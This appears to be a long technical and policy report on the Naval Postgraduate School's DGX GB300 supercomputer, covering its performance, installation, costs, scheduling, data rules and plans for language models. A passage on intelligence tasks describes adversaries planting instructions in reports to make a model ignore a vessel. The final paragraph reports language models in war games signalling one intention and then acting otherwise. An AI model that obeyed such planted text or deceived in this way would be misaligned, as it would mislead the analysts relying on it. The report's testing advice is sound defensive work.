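The school's table of specifications has no FP64 figure. Nvidia's datasheets for the rack and its predecessor do, and they show a very large drop:

| | GB200 NVL72 (previous) | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 | 720 PFLOPS | 1,080 PFLOPS |
| Dense FP8 | 360 PFLOPS | 360 PFLOPS |
| FP32 | 5.76 PFLOPS | 6 PFLOPS |
| FP64 | 2.88 PFLOPS | 0.1 PFLOPS |
| GPU memory | 13.4 TB | 20 TB |

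Nvidia raised dense FP4 speed by 50% and cut FP64 speed by a factor of about 29. The speed of FP32, a 32-bit format accurate enough for some simulations, stayed about the same.

The most likely reason is space on the chip. Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra have the same number of transistors and use the same manufacturing process, so extra circuits for one format have to replace something else. FP64 circuits are big because a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, as does the work of multiplying long numbers by hand. An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits and an FP4 number has two, so multiplying two FP64 numbers takes 2,809 single-digit products, compared with four for FP4.

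*Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) also found the cut in Nvidia's programming documentation. Each streaming multiprocessor can finish two FP64 additions per clock cycle on Blackwell Ultra, down from 64 on the older chip. Nvidia cut the speed of INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers, by about the same factor. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) attributes the INT8 cut to Nvidia giving the space to low-precision floating-point units, and the same explanation probably holds for FP64. Cutting FP64 makes commercial sense because Nvidia designed this rack for AI companies, which have little use for it.

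NPS was somewhat unlucky in the generation of chip it received. The next generation, Rubin, partly restores FP64 speed, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. A GB200 would have been much better for traditional simulation and still good for AI.

Actual programs slow down less than 29-fold, though still by a large factor, because they also spend time moving data and on other tasks that the cut did not affect. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* reports that the main routine of Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics, took 16 times as long on a B300 as on a B200. LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms, ran 2.6 to 2.7 times slower in FP64 on a B300 than on an H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. Weather and ocean models vary in how much FP64 they need, so the effect on the school's forecasting research will depend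 on the model.

Software may recover some of the lost speed by emulation, which builds one accurate multiplication out of many low-precision ones. One approach, the Ozaki scheme, uses remainders. For example, 11 can be multiplied by 13 using only small numbers. Dividing each by 5, 6 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 5 and 4 for 11, and 3, 1 and 6 for 13. Multiplying the matching pairs gives 3, 5 and 24, and dividing the 24 by 7 leaves 3. The only number below 210 (5 × 6 × 7) with remainders of 3, 5 and 3 is 143, the product of 11 and 13. The GPU does the same with larger divisors on whole grids of numbers.

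Matsuoka (2026), in *Ozaki 2.5*, calculated how fast this could run on a GB300. The method needs 37 rounds of FP8 arithmetic for each FP64 result, so its ceiling is 5,000 ÷ 37, or about 135 teraflops per GPU, while the chip's own FP64 circuits reach about 1.4. That would be 9.7 PFLOPS for the rack. But Matsuoka modelled these speeds rather than measured them, and the method only speeds up the multiplication of large grids of numbers, while many simulations spend most of their time on other things. Emulation also uses a lot of memory, which is why AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, is less enthusiastic about it, according to the online reference note *Ozaki scheme*.

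### Is it the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer?

Military Times wrote at the launch that the base in Monterey was "now home to the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer", and The Next Web made the same claim. Neither gave a performance measure to support it. Nvidia markets the DGX GB300 as the "highest-performing" AI system available for enterprises, and Military Times repeated a version of that phrase. The claim about the Pentagon may have come from Nvidia's marketing.

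The natural comparison is with the military laboratories' supercomputers, which come from the Defense Department's High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP). The table combines figures from the program's *Unclassified Systems*, a list from late 2024, with two purchases reported in its *Two New Supercomputers at AFRL DoD Supercomputing Resource Center* (AFRL is the Air Force Research Laboratory). It also includes an Army machine from the June 2026 edition of TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

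| System | Operator | Peak FP64 (PFLOPS) | Main processors for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueback | Navy | 17.7 | 128 AMD MI300A |
| Carpenter | Army engineers | 17.65 | None |
| Two new AFRL systems | Air Force | 13 together | 64 Nvidia H100 |
| Narwhal | Navy | 13.5 | 96 Nvidia V100 |
| Raider | Air Force | 9 | 128 Nvidia A100 |
| Nautilus | Navy | 8.5 | 128 Nvidia A100 |
| Warhawk | Air Force | 6.86 | 80 Nvidia V100 |
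| Army Research Laboratory system | Army | 6.84 | None listed |
| DGX GB300 | NPS | 0.1 | 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra |

The HPCMP does not state the precision of its figures, but FP64 is the convention, and Narwhal's rating fits it. Narwhal's 308,480 processor cores, at 2.6 billion cycles a second and 16 FP64 operations per cycle, provide 12.8 PFLOPS, and its GPUs would account for the rest of the rating.

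The claim is therefore wrong at FP64. Blueback and Carpenter are each more than 170 times as fast as the DGX GB300, and even the Army Research Laboratory's machine, which ranked 309th in the world, is 68 times as fast. If emulation reached its full theoretical speed, the DGX GB300 would overtake Raider on suitable work but would still be slower than Narwhal, Carpenter and Blueback. Narwhal also has 640 TB of memory, about 17 times as much as the DGX GB300, so the Military Times headline was wrong to call the DGX GB300 the "largest" military supercomputer.

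At AI precisions, the claim is much more plausible. An H100 can do at most 2 PFLOPS of dense FP8, so the 64 in the two new AFRL systems have a combined limit of 128 PFLOPS, compared with 360 for the DGX GB300. The A100s and V100s are too old to have FP8 circuits. Blueback comes closest, but it would need about 2.8 PFLOPS from each of its 128 AMD processors to match the DGX GB300, and AMD rates them at roughly 2. The school's lead is even larger at FP4, because none of the AI processors in the other systems has circuits for that format.

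So the claim could hold for dense FP8 and FP4 arithmetic among the systems that the HPCMP publicly describes. A broader claim would be risky, because the programme also has restricted-access systems whose hardware it does not list, and other parts of the military may own or rent large numbers of AI chips. The lead over Blueback at FP8 is also less than twofold, so one ordinary purchase could end it. "The most powerful publicly known AI supercomputer at a US military institution" might have been a fair description in July 2026.

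### The scale of frontier AI

The machine is tiny compared with those used by the companies that build the leading AI models. Its computing hardware draws about 135 kilowatts at peak. Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, has about 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, about 7,000 times as much, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Colossus 2 was the largest in September 2026, but by November Epoch AI put Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle ahead with 1,037 megawatts, nearly 7,700 times the power of the school's machine.

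These ratios are approximate because Epoch AI works partly from satellite images of cooling equipment. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 2, that means a ratio of roughly 5,000 to 10,000.

Power is also an indirect measure, because some chips do more with each watt than others, but comparing computing speed gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s. At dense FP8, a Blackwell Ultra GPU is as fast as 2.5 H100s, so the school's 72 GPUs are equivalent to 180 H100s, and Colossus 2 would have about 7,800 times their capacity. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, more than 500 times what NPS has now.

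The school could not realistically train a frontier model on this machine. Nvidia researchers estimated in 2025 that training one takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops, or at least 10²⁵ operations. The DGX GB300 would need almost eleven months for 10²⁵ operations and nearly nine years for 10²⁶, even if it ran without interruption at its full dense FP8 speed.

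## Installing the machine and sharing it among users

The DGX GB300 fills three cabinets. The left one contains the GPUs and CPUs and draws up to 135 kilowatts, roughly as much as 90 electric room heaters. The other two hold support equipment. The school put all three cabinets in an existing computer room designed for older equipment that did not need liquid cooling.

### Fitting the machine into an existing room

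Engineers had to assess the room and upgrade it to handle the extra power, heat and liquid, according to Vertiv's *Redefining national defense with AI*, the fullest account of the installation. The Naval Postgraduate School says the machine runs within its existing power and water capacity. Probably the campus had enough electricity and water, but the room lacked the equipment to deliver them to one very dense cabinet. Neither the cost of this work nor who paid the general contractor is public.

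Vertiv supplied the racks, power equipment, cooling and monitoring as a package designed for this model of computer. Vertiv's *Spotlight* says the package supports racks of up to 142 kW, so the school's peak of 135 kW leaves a margin of about 5%. Installers anchored the equipment to the floor to meet California's standards, since Monterey is prone to earthquakes.

Electricity reaches the machine at 480 volts through an uninterruptible power supply, which smooths the current and covers short interruptions. Two distribution units divide it among the racks. Power shelves then convert it to low-voltage direct current, which a metal bar running down the rack carries to the trays. The bar runs at about 50 volts in the earlier DGX GB200, according to Nvidia's *Hardware*. At 50 volts, delivering 135 kW takes 2,700 amps, far too much for ordinary cables.

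The DGX GB200 has eight power shelves of 33 kW each. Four can supply 132 kW, more than the 120 kW the rack draws, so the rack can keep running if half the shelves fail. The GB300's peak draw is 135 kW, 3 kW more than four shelves of that size can supply. Vertiv's racks also take up to eight shelves each, but the company does not say how many it installed in Monterey or how much power each can supply.

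Training further strains the power supply because the GPUs work in step. They all calculate, then all pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together. Nvidia has developed power shelves for the GB300 that store energy during the pauses and release it during the peaks. In a test with a language model, these shelves cut peak demand on the grid by 30%. It is unclear whether the school has them.

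### Two loops of liquid

Most of the heat leaves the machine in liquid. Lenovo, which sells its own version of the GB300 rack, says that liquid removes 118 kW and air 18 kW. The total is almost the same as the school's figure, so the split between liquid and air is probably similar in Monterey. Water that warms by 10°C can carry away 118 kW at a flow of less than three litres a second, while air warming by the same amount would have to flow through the cabinet at nearly ten cubic metres a second.

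In the school's machine, a heat-transfer fluid circulates in a closed loop through metal plates that sit on the processors. Heat exchangers pass the heat to a second closed loop, filled with water, and pumps send that water to the roof to cool. Vertiv supplied three coolant distribution units to connect the loops. Because the loops are separate, dirt in the building's water can't clog the narrow channels beside the chips. Vertiv also fitted cooling units to the rear doors for the air-cooled parts, such as network and storage devices.

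Liquid cooling makes repairs harder because, as TechSpot points out, breaking the seal to replace one server or GPU can compromise the whole loop. Manufacturers therefore use fittings that close without dripping when a technician disconnects them.

Vertiv also planned the order of installation and supported the testing. Nvidia provides standard baseline tests that staff can run on a single rack before letting users in. Neither company has published test results for the machine in Monterey, so its actual speed is unknown.

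### Storage

DDN and VAST Data both contributed storage technology. Hayes (2026), a vice president at VAST, says in *Building the AI Foundation for the Next Generation of Public-Sector Missions* that the company donated "data management and storage infrastructure". VAST's software can present files held in several places as one collection, which would let a researcher in Monterey train a model on data from a remote field site. DDN's *Advancing AI for National Security* calls the company's contribution a "data intelligence foundation", which seems to mean fast storage and software to manage it. Neither company states how much data its equipment holds or how the work is split between the two systems.

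The compute trays probably have their own storage. Each tray of the DGX GB200 has four 3.84-terabyte (TB) data drives, or about 276 TB across 18 trays. Nvidia spreads data across all four drives for speed, without keeping a spare copy. If one drive fails, the tray loses the data on all four, so they suit only temporary files.

Slow storage can waste much of a fast computer's time. A training program regularly saves its state so that it can resume after a fault. If the state took up 10 TB and the storage accepted 10 GB a second, each save would take almost 17 minutes. If the program saved once an hour and the GPUs waited each time, they would be idle more than a quarter of the time.

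### What it costs to run

Running constantly at their 135 kW peak, the compute components would use about 1,183 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year (135 kW × 8,760 hours). The school expects the average load to be 50 to 80% of the peak, which gives about 590 to 950 MWh. It does not state what it pays for electricity. At an illustrative 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be roughly $118,000 to $189,000 a year. Each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $6,000 to $9,500 to the annual bill.

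The actual bill will be higher because these figures leave out the support cabinets, the pumps and the rooftop cooling. If that equipment added 30%, which is again only an illustration, the range would be about $154,000 to $246,000.

An idle machine uses much less power than a busy one. A manual by Nvidia (2025) shows a DGX GB200 whose 72 idle GPUs drew 11.6 kW and whose CPUs drew another 1.6 kW, together about a tenth of the rack's full power. Leaving the machine unused would therefore waste relatively little electricity but nearly all of the machine's value.

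The school may be able to save energy with a power setting in Mission Control, Nvidia's software for managing the machine, but it would have to wait for a later version than 2.3. According to its release notes, version 2.3 does not support energy-saving power profiles on GB300 racks. Nvidia advertises that the setting gives 93% of full performance for 85% of the power, which would cut the energy for each calculation by about 9%.

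Electricity is unlikely to be the biggest expense. The school needs people who can maintain the cooling, update the software and help researchers adapt their programs, and two or three specialists could easily cost more than the power. It must also pay for repairs and support that the donors do not cover. Saving to replace the machine after five years would take $600,000 a year if a rack costs $3 million, or about $3 million a year at The Next Web's unconfirmed estimate of about $15 million for the system. The school could decide not to replace the machine, or hope for another gift, but then its courses and research would depend on a computer with no planned successor.

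### Dividing up the GPU-hours

The machine can provide at most 630,720 GPU-hours a year. Split equally among the school's roughly 2,100 resident students and faculty, that is about 300 GPU-hours each, enough to use one GPU for twelve and a half days or the whole machine for a little over four hours. Repairs and gaps between jobs will reduce this. If the GPUs were busy 80% of the time, each person would get 240 GPU-hours.

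Most of these people will probably never need the machine, so those who do could get more than an equal share. If 100 people used it, each could have about 6,300 GPU-hours, enough to keep one GPU busy for more than eight months. Outside demand could reduce those shares. In 2025 the Naval Postgraduate School Foundation wrote that the system would also support "thousands of external partners".

One long job can upset any such division. If a team trains a model on all 72 GPUs for 30 days, it uses 51,840 GPU-hours, which is only about 8% of the year's supply but equals the shares of 173 people. Nobody else can run anything that month, including a student whose thesis is due. If the model fits on eight GPUs and runs just as efficiently there, the same work takes nine months and leaves 64 GPUs free, which nearly everyone except the team would prefer.

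### How a scheduler decides

A scheduler is a program that decides which jobs run and when. Each user states how many GPUs a job needs and for how long, and the scheduler places the job in a queue. Mission Control can use Slurm, a scheduler common on university supercomputers, or Nvidia's own Run:ai. The school's choice is not public.

Slurm can rank jobs by a weighted sum of several factors, each between 0 and 1, and administrators choose the weights. Two common factors are waiting time and fair share. One of Slurm's formulas for fair share is 2^(−U/S), where U is a group's portion of recent use and S is the portion that administrators have assigned to it. A group scores 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if it has used exactly its portion, and 0.25 if it has used twice its portion.

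Suppose the weights are 1,000 for waiting time and 2,000 for fair share. An ocean research group has used twice its portion, and its next job has waited long enough to earn the full score for waiting. That job's priority is 1,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 0.25 = 1,500. A student from a group that has used nothing submitted a job a minute ago. Its priority is 1,000 × 0 + 2,000 × 1 = 2,000, so it runs first. Choosing the weights means deciding whose work matters more, and the school could add another term for urgent work from the fleet.

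Large jobs are also hard to schedule because they need many GPUs to be free at once. If 60 GPUs are free and the other 12 are busy for six more hours, a job that needs all 72 has to wait. Meanwhile, the scheduler can fill the 60 only with small jobs whose stated time limit is under six hours. If there are none, 360 GPU-hours go unused, more than one person's equal share for a year. Users who ask for far more time than they need, just to be safe, make this more likely.

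Many universities also cap the size and length of jobs. UConn's *Storrs HPC Usage Policy* limits a job to either seven days on four nodes (separate computers within the cluster) or six hours on 16 nodes. If NPS treated each tray as a node and adopted the first limit, one job could use at most 16 GPUs for a week, or 2,688 GPU-hours. This would protect other users but rule out training a model that needs the whole rack, which is arguably the best reason to have one.

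Besides passing jobs to a scheduler, Mission Control continuously checks the hardware and has dashboards for GPU use, storage, power and leaks. When it detects that a job has failed, it can isolate the fault and restart the job. Nvidia says this recovery is ten times faster than before, but it publishes no measurements from a school like NPS. In version 2.3, a link between Slurm and a preview of the power-management service could block jobs and return them to the queue indefinitely, so Nvidia advised administrators to switch the link off.

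### Who may use the machine

The Naval Postgraduate School describes the DGX GB300 as a shared research resource for its faculty and students. Government organizations, military commands, laboratories and "appropriate" companies can also get access through approved research with the school. The school's chief information officer said at the launch that staff would have to manage this demand carefully at first.

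The school has published no rules on how to apply for time on the machine, how much time each group may have, how long a job may run or whose work comes first. It has also not said what makes a company "appropriate". It may well have such rules internally. The Naval Postgraduate School's *High Performance Computing* refers users of the school's older supercomputer, Hamming, to a separate website for access procedures and requires a login to see the list of research projects.

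Most researchers will probably start on Hamming, a computer the school has run and periodically upgraded since 2009. It is named after Richard Hamming, a mathematician who taught at NPS. The Naval Postgraduate School's *AI-HPC* recommends it as the starting point for most users and says that the new machine complements it. This seems sensible because Hamming handles traditional simulations as well as AI, and a student can debug a program there without tying up a scarcer GPU.

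The Navy DSRC, the Navy's own supercomputing centre, warns that it may delete files left unused in its main working area for 21 days, without notifying the owner first. NPS has not published an equivalent rule for the DGX GB300.

### Which data may go on it

The machine adds computing capacity to the school's NPS.edu network, which handles unclassified academic work. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *FY2018 ITACS Annual Accountability Report*, the school also ran a military network and a connection to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret information. Each network has different rules, which largely determine what data a researcher may use on it.

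Classified information is information whose release could damage national security, as judged by an authorized official. Readers need a security clearance and a reason to see it, and it may be stored only on systems approved for its level. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is less sensitive, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it. It can include technical drawings of military equipment and people's private records. Before the government created this category, agencies used more than 100 markings for such material, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*.

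Classified data therefore cannot go on the DGX GB300 while it is on NPS.edu. It is less clear whether CUI can, because the school has published no rule on CUI for this machine. This matters because the school wants to train models on data from military operations and adapt language models for intelligence work, and much of that data would be at least CUI. The school also plans to train on artificial data, perhaps partly to avoid this problem, but someone still has to check that the artificial data do not reveal the real data they were based on.

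A language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so a model trained on CUI would probably need the same protection as the original files. A researcher could not post it on a public website with the thesis.

The machine could in principle be moved to a more restricted network, because version 2.3 of Mission Control can run with no connection to outside networks. But the move would shut out many of the people the school says it installed the machine for, and staff would have to clear its memory and storage thoroughly before reconnecting it to NPS.edu.

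### International students

Sharing the machine is more complicated at NPS than at a purely American command because NPS also teaches officers from allied countries. Some unclassified technical information is subject to export control because its unrestricted release could help adversaries of the United States. The Naval Postgraduate School's *DoR Policy Statement* says that exports include research data, software and algorithms as well as physical goods. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology generally counts as an export, even if it happens in a laboratory in California.

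An allied officer can still use the machine for many projects. Training a weather model on public data, for instance, would normally raise no export problem. But if the officer's American classmate is working on missile guidance, the school has to prevent the officer from accessing that project's files, programs and results. It needs to know each user's nationality and permissions, give every project separate storage, and review work before releasing it. The author and the sponsoring agency begin that review, and the Navy International Programs Office may also take part, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Documents*.

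Software can enforce some of these boundaries if someone has set them correctly. Mission Control can separate groups of users from one another. Its web portal, LaunchPad, checks a user's identity, but in version 2.3 that check does not control what the user may do, so administrators have to set permissions elsewhere.

Other institutions publish at least part of their rules. UC Santa Cruz's *End User License Agreement (EULA)* gives basic accounts to anyone with university credentials, but privileged accounts need a faculty sponsor with a current export-control statement on file. The US Naval Academy's *USNAINST 5230.1D Information Technology and Cybersecurity Policy and Standards* lists a section on computing services for exchange students. NPS has general guidance on export control but has published no rule on whether international students may use the DGX GB300, or on which projects. A version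 of the Santa Cruz rule could work at NPS, where nearly every student already has a faculty adviser.

### Common failures and their signs

There is no public record of the following faults on the school's new machine, but shared computers of this kind are prone to them.

| Failure | Typical sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Idle GPUs | GPU use stays near zero while other jobs wait | A user reserved four GPUs for a program that uses one, or left a session open |
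| Slow storage | Use of many GPUs drops at the same moments, while storage runs at its limit | The program saves too often or reads huge numbers of small files |
| Coolant fault | Temperatures rise, flow drops or a leak sensor trips, and the GPUs may slow down | A failing pump, a blocked filter or a loose fitting |
| Data on the wrong network | A user notices a restricted marking, or a transfer record shows an unexpected source | Someone copied a file without checking where it could go |

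The first two faults mainly waste time, and staff can often fix them by helping the user change the program. A leak is more urgent. Administrators can set Mission Control to respond automatically, but they have to decide in advance when it should cut the power. If it does so at the first sign of moisture, a false alarm could destroy hours of work for everyone on the rack, but waiting for confirmation could let a real leak ruin equipment that the school may not be able to afford to replace.

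Misplaced data are the hardest problem to notice because the job runs normally and every performance dashboard looks fine. When staff find a misplaced file, they normally isolate the affected system and tell the security office. Deleting the file first is a mistake. The security office then has to find out who opened the file and where copies went. Copies could be in a tray's temporary storage, in a saved state of a model, or at another institution. The school has a fast connection for sending large datasets to outside partners, so a misplaced file could leave Monterey before anyone noticed its marking.

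## Training and running language models

NPS GPT, the school's planned language model service, would run on the DGX GB300. Randolph Pugh of the AI Task Force described it to Nvidia in October 2025 as a general tool "for people to use" and gave one reason for running it on campus, "added privacy". Drafts that officers now paste into a commercial chatbot go to a server someone else runs, but NPS GPT would keep them on the school's network and let the school decide who could read the logs and when to delete them. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the system was for handling sensitive data.

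There is no public sign that NPS GPT is in service. Nvidia's account of the July launch doesn't mention it, nor does the school's web page on the machine. Neither Nvidia nor the school has said which model it would use or who could log in. The trade publication MeriTalk lists two Nvidia products at the school's AI Technology Center that would suit such a service: NeMo, which developers use to adapt models, and NIM, which makes finished models available to users.

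Navy policy may be a bigger obstacle than technology. On 28 January 2026, Navy leaders ordered all commands to move to GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for commercial chatbots, by 30 April (Edwards, 2026, *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*). Commands had 15 days to report every generative AI tool they had or planned, and the Navy was to start consolidating those tools soon afterwards. As a Navy command, NPS presumably had to report NPS GPT, but the Navy's decision about it is not public.

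The Air Force chose to retire its chatbot, NIPRGPT, while the Army kept some access to its older models, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Air Force had built NIPRGPT on customised versions of publicly available models, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* explains. NPS would probably build its own service in much the same way.

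### What the Pentagon already offers

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Users can chat and ask questions about documents they upload. By late September, about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff had used it, roughly half a million almost every day (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher figure within days, so officials may have been counting different things.

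This weakens the privacy argument for NPS GPT. The department has cleared GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information, though not for health records or personally identifiable information. NPS has not published a rule for the DGX GB300, so an officer with a sensitive but unclassified draft has clearer permission to use the commercial service. The department also plans to put these models on its secret and top-secret networks.

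Control over the model is a better reason to run one in Monterey. A student with the weights can change them, examine what happens inside the network, or keep one version unchanged so that someone else can repeat the experiment later. A commercial chatbot allows little of this. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaint that GenAI.mil had no API through which other programs could use a model, and that agents were impossible to build there. Another official had said in April that staff had already built 100,000 agents on it. Access may vary, or the second official may have been counting very simple agents.

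Access to commercial models can also change suddenly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department refused them. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is fighting in court, and by September had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said relying on one model had been a mistake in any case. A research project on an open model would be less exposed to a contract dispute, although the department could still ban a particular developer's models.

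NPS GPT is considerably easier to justify as a research platform than as an everyday chatbot, where it would have to compete with much stronger models that its users already get for free.

### Running, adapting or building a model

Running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, takes the least computing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, fits in 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so each of the school's 72 GPUs could hold its own copy. In January 2025 the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, so the school would probably choose an American one.

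Such a model has no information about the school's own documents, but it can use them without retraining through retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the user's question. This suits facts that change, such as which ships are in port, because staff can update a document or restrict who sees it much more easily than they can remove a fact from a model's weights.

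Fine-tuning is more useful for changing how a model behaves, such as by making it write orders in the Navy's format or recognise abbreviations. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. For a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 16.8 million, LoRA might add one grid of 4,096 × 16 and another of 16 × 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. The computer then trains only 131,072 new weights, about 0.8% of the original number.

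However, fine-tuning can damage other abilities. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even harmless training data could make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. After fine-tuning, staff should repeat the general and safety tests as well as check that the orders look right.

Training from scratch lets the school control everything the model learns from, which matters if it suspects that someone has planted false material in public data. It also makes sense for sonar recordings or ship tracks, where there may be no good model to start from. It is hard to justify for ordinary language, because most of the text would have to come from the same public sources that other developers have already used. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, far more than the school could collect from its own papers.

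### How long training takes

A rule of thumb for the number of operations in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are essentially the weights. To process one token, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per weight. It then works backwards from the error, using two more operations per weight to find how each layer's inputs affected the error and another two to find how the weight itself did. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the computation needed to train on very long documents. For mixture-of-experts models, only the weights used to process a given token count.

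Suppose the school trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations. The machine's dense FP8 peak is 360 PFLOPS, and at an assumed 40% utilisation it would deliver 144 PFLOPS, or 1.44 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training would take about 333,000 seconds, a little under four days. The table applies the same calculation to other jobs, each using the whole machine:

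| Job | Operations | Time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 minutes |
| Train the same model further on 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 8 hours |
| Train 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 3.9 days |
| Train 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 58 days |
| Train 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 506 days |

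The last two rows roughly match Meta's training of its Llama 3 models in 2024. The four-day model would be trained on about a fifteenth as much text as the free Llama 3 model of the same size, which was two years old when the machine opened. The 70-billion-parameter job would take 875,000 GPU-hours, or the whole machine for almost 17 months.

The 40% figure is in line with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), which reported 38 to 43% for Meta's largest model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. But Meta trained in a 16-bit format. FP8 doubles the arithmetic peak without doubling the speed of the memory or network, so a program will usually reach a smaller share of that peak.

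DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 billion active parameters and 2.66 million GPU-hours. By the rule above, each GPU averaged about 340 teraflops, or 17% of its FP8 peak. At 17% of peak, the four-day job would take nine days and the 506-day job more than three years. NPS might do better, because DeepSeek's chips had slower links and its mixture-of-experts design needed a lot of communication between them. A team booking time on the machine would be wise to allow at least twice the time estimated at 40% of peak until someone has measured what the machine achieves.

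### How much memory a model needs

At FP8, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 70 GB, about a quarter of one GPU's memory. The GPUs also store intermediate results for every token in a conversation. For Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model, these results take up about 0.33 megabytes per token in a 16-bit format, or 2.6 GB for an 8,000-token conversation. If all 2,100 resident students and faculty held such a conversation at once, the results would take up 5.5 terabytes (TB), a little over a quarter of the machine's GPU memory.

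Training takes far more memory per parameter than running a model. A common setup needs 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its latest correction, four for a more exact copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that smooth the corrections. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB and fits on one GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.12 TB, which would almost fill four GPUs, so a team would probably use at least eight. With LoRA, the same model could fit on one GPU, since the computer keeps corrections and averages only for the small grids it adds.

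The machine's 20.7 TB of GPU memory could hold the training state for a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter, with no room for anything else. Training that model on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers often use, would take about 45 years, so training time limits the size of model the school can train more than memory does.

### Planning and intelligence

The Naval Postgraduate School lists naval planning, intelligence and operations as uses for fine-tuned language models, but it has not published designs or tests for them. For planning, researchers could start with an open-weight model, let it retrieve doctrine and past plans, and fine-tune it on examples that experienced planners consider good. The model could then draft several plans for a staff to compare.

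To test the model, the school could take 40 old exercises that it has never seen. The model and a team of officers would each write a plan for every exercise, and other planners would choose the better one without knowing who wrote it. If these planners chose at random, they would pick the model's plan 26 or more times in only about 4% of such tests. A separate program should check the arithmetic, because the planners may miss errors such as sending a ship with a 4,000-mile range on a 4,600-mile route.

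Some intelligence tasks are more routine and easier to score, such as finding the ship, place and time in thousands of reports. Suppose analysts have marked 100 sightings in a set of reports, and the model returns 90, of which 81 are right. Its precision is 81 out of 90, or 90%, and its recall is 81 out of 100, or 81%. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the task. For example, missing a submarine is probably worse than raising a false alarm that an analyst can dismiss in a minute.

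Averages also don't show how the model responds to deliberate attacks. An adversary may have written some of the reports, and could include instructions to the model, such as to ignore a certain vessel. Testers should plant such instructions and count how often the model follows them. They should also give it questions whose answers aren't in the reports and check whether its response notes this or contains a made-up answer.

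### Training agents on tactics

The school's plan for "multi-agent AI training" on fleet tactics could use reinforcement learning without language models. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation and gets a score, and the computer adjusts the program's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. One team of agents might control ships searching a strait while another controls submarines trying to cross it. As each side improves, the other faces a harder opponent. This method, called self-play, is also on the school's list.

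Both sides may become good at beating each other and little else. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that had learned the board game Go by playing itself and could beat the best humans. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, though it played poorly by ordinary standards. It had found a kind of position that KataGo misjudged and had rarely encountered in training.

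Unlike Go, naval combat does not have fixed and fully known rules. Researchers should therefore test the agents against opponents from outside the training group, including officers, and in a different simulator with changed sensor ranges and weapon speeds. If a tactic works only when sonar reaches exactly 20 miles, the agents have probably learned a quirk of the simulation. The hardware may also be a limit, because many combat simulators run on CPUs and the DGX GB300 has only 36.

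### Language models in war games

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose to give way, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They often signalled one intention and then did something else.

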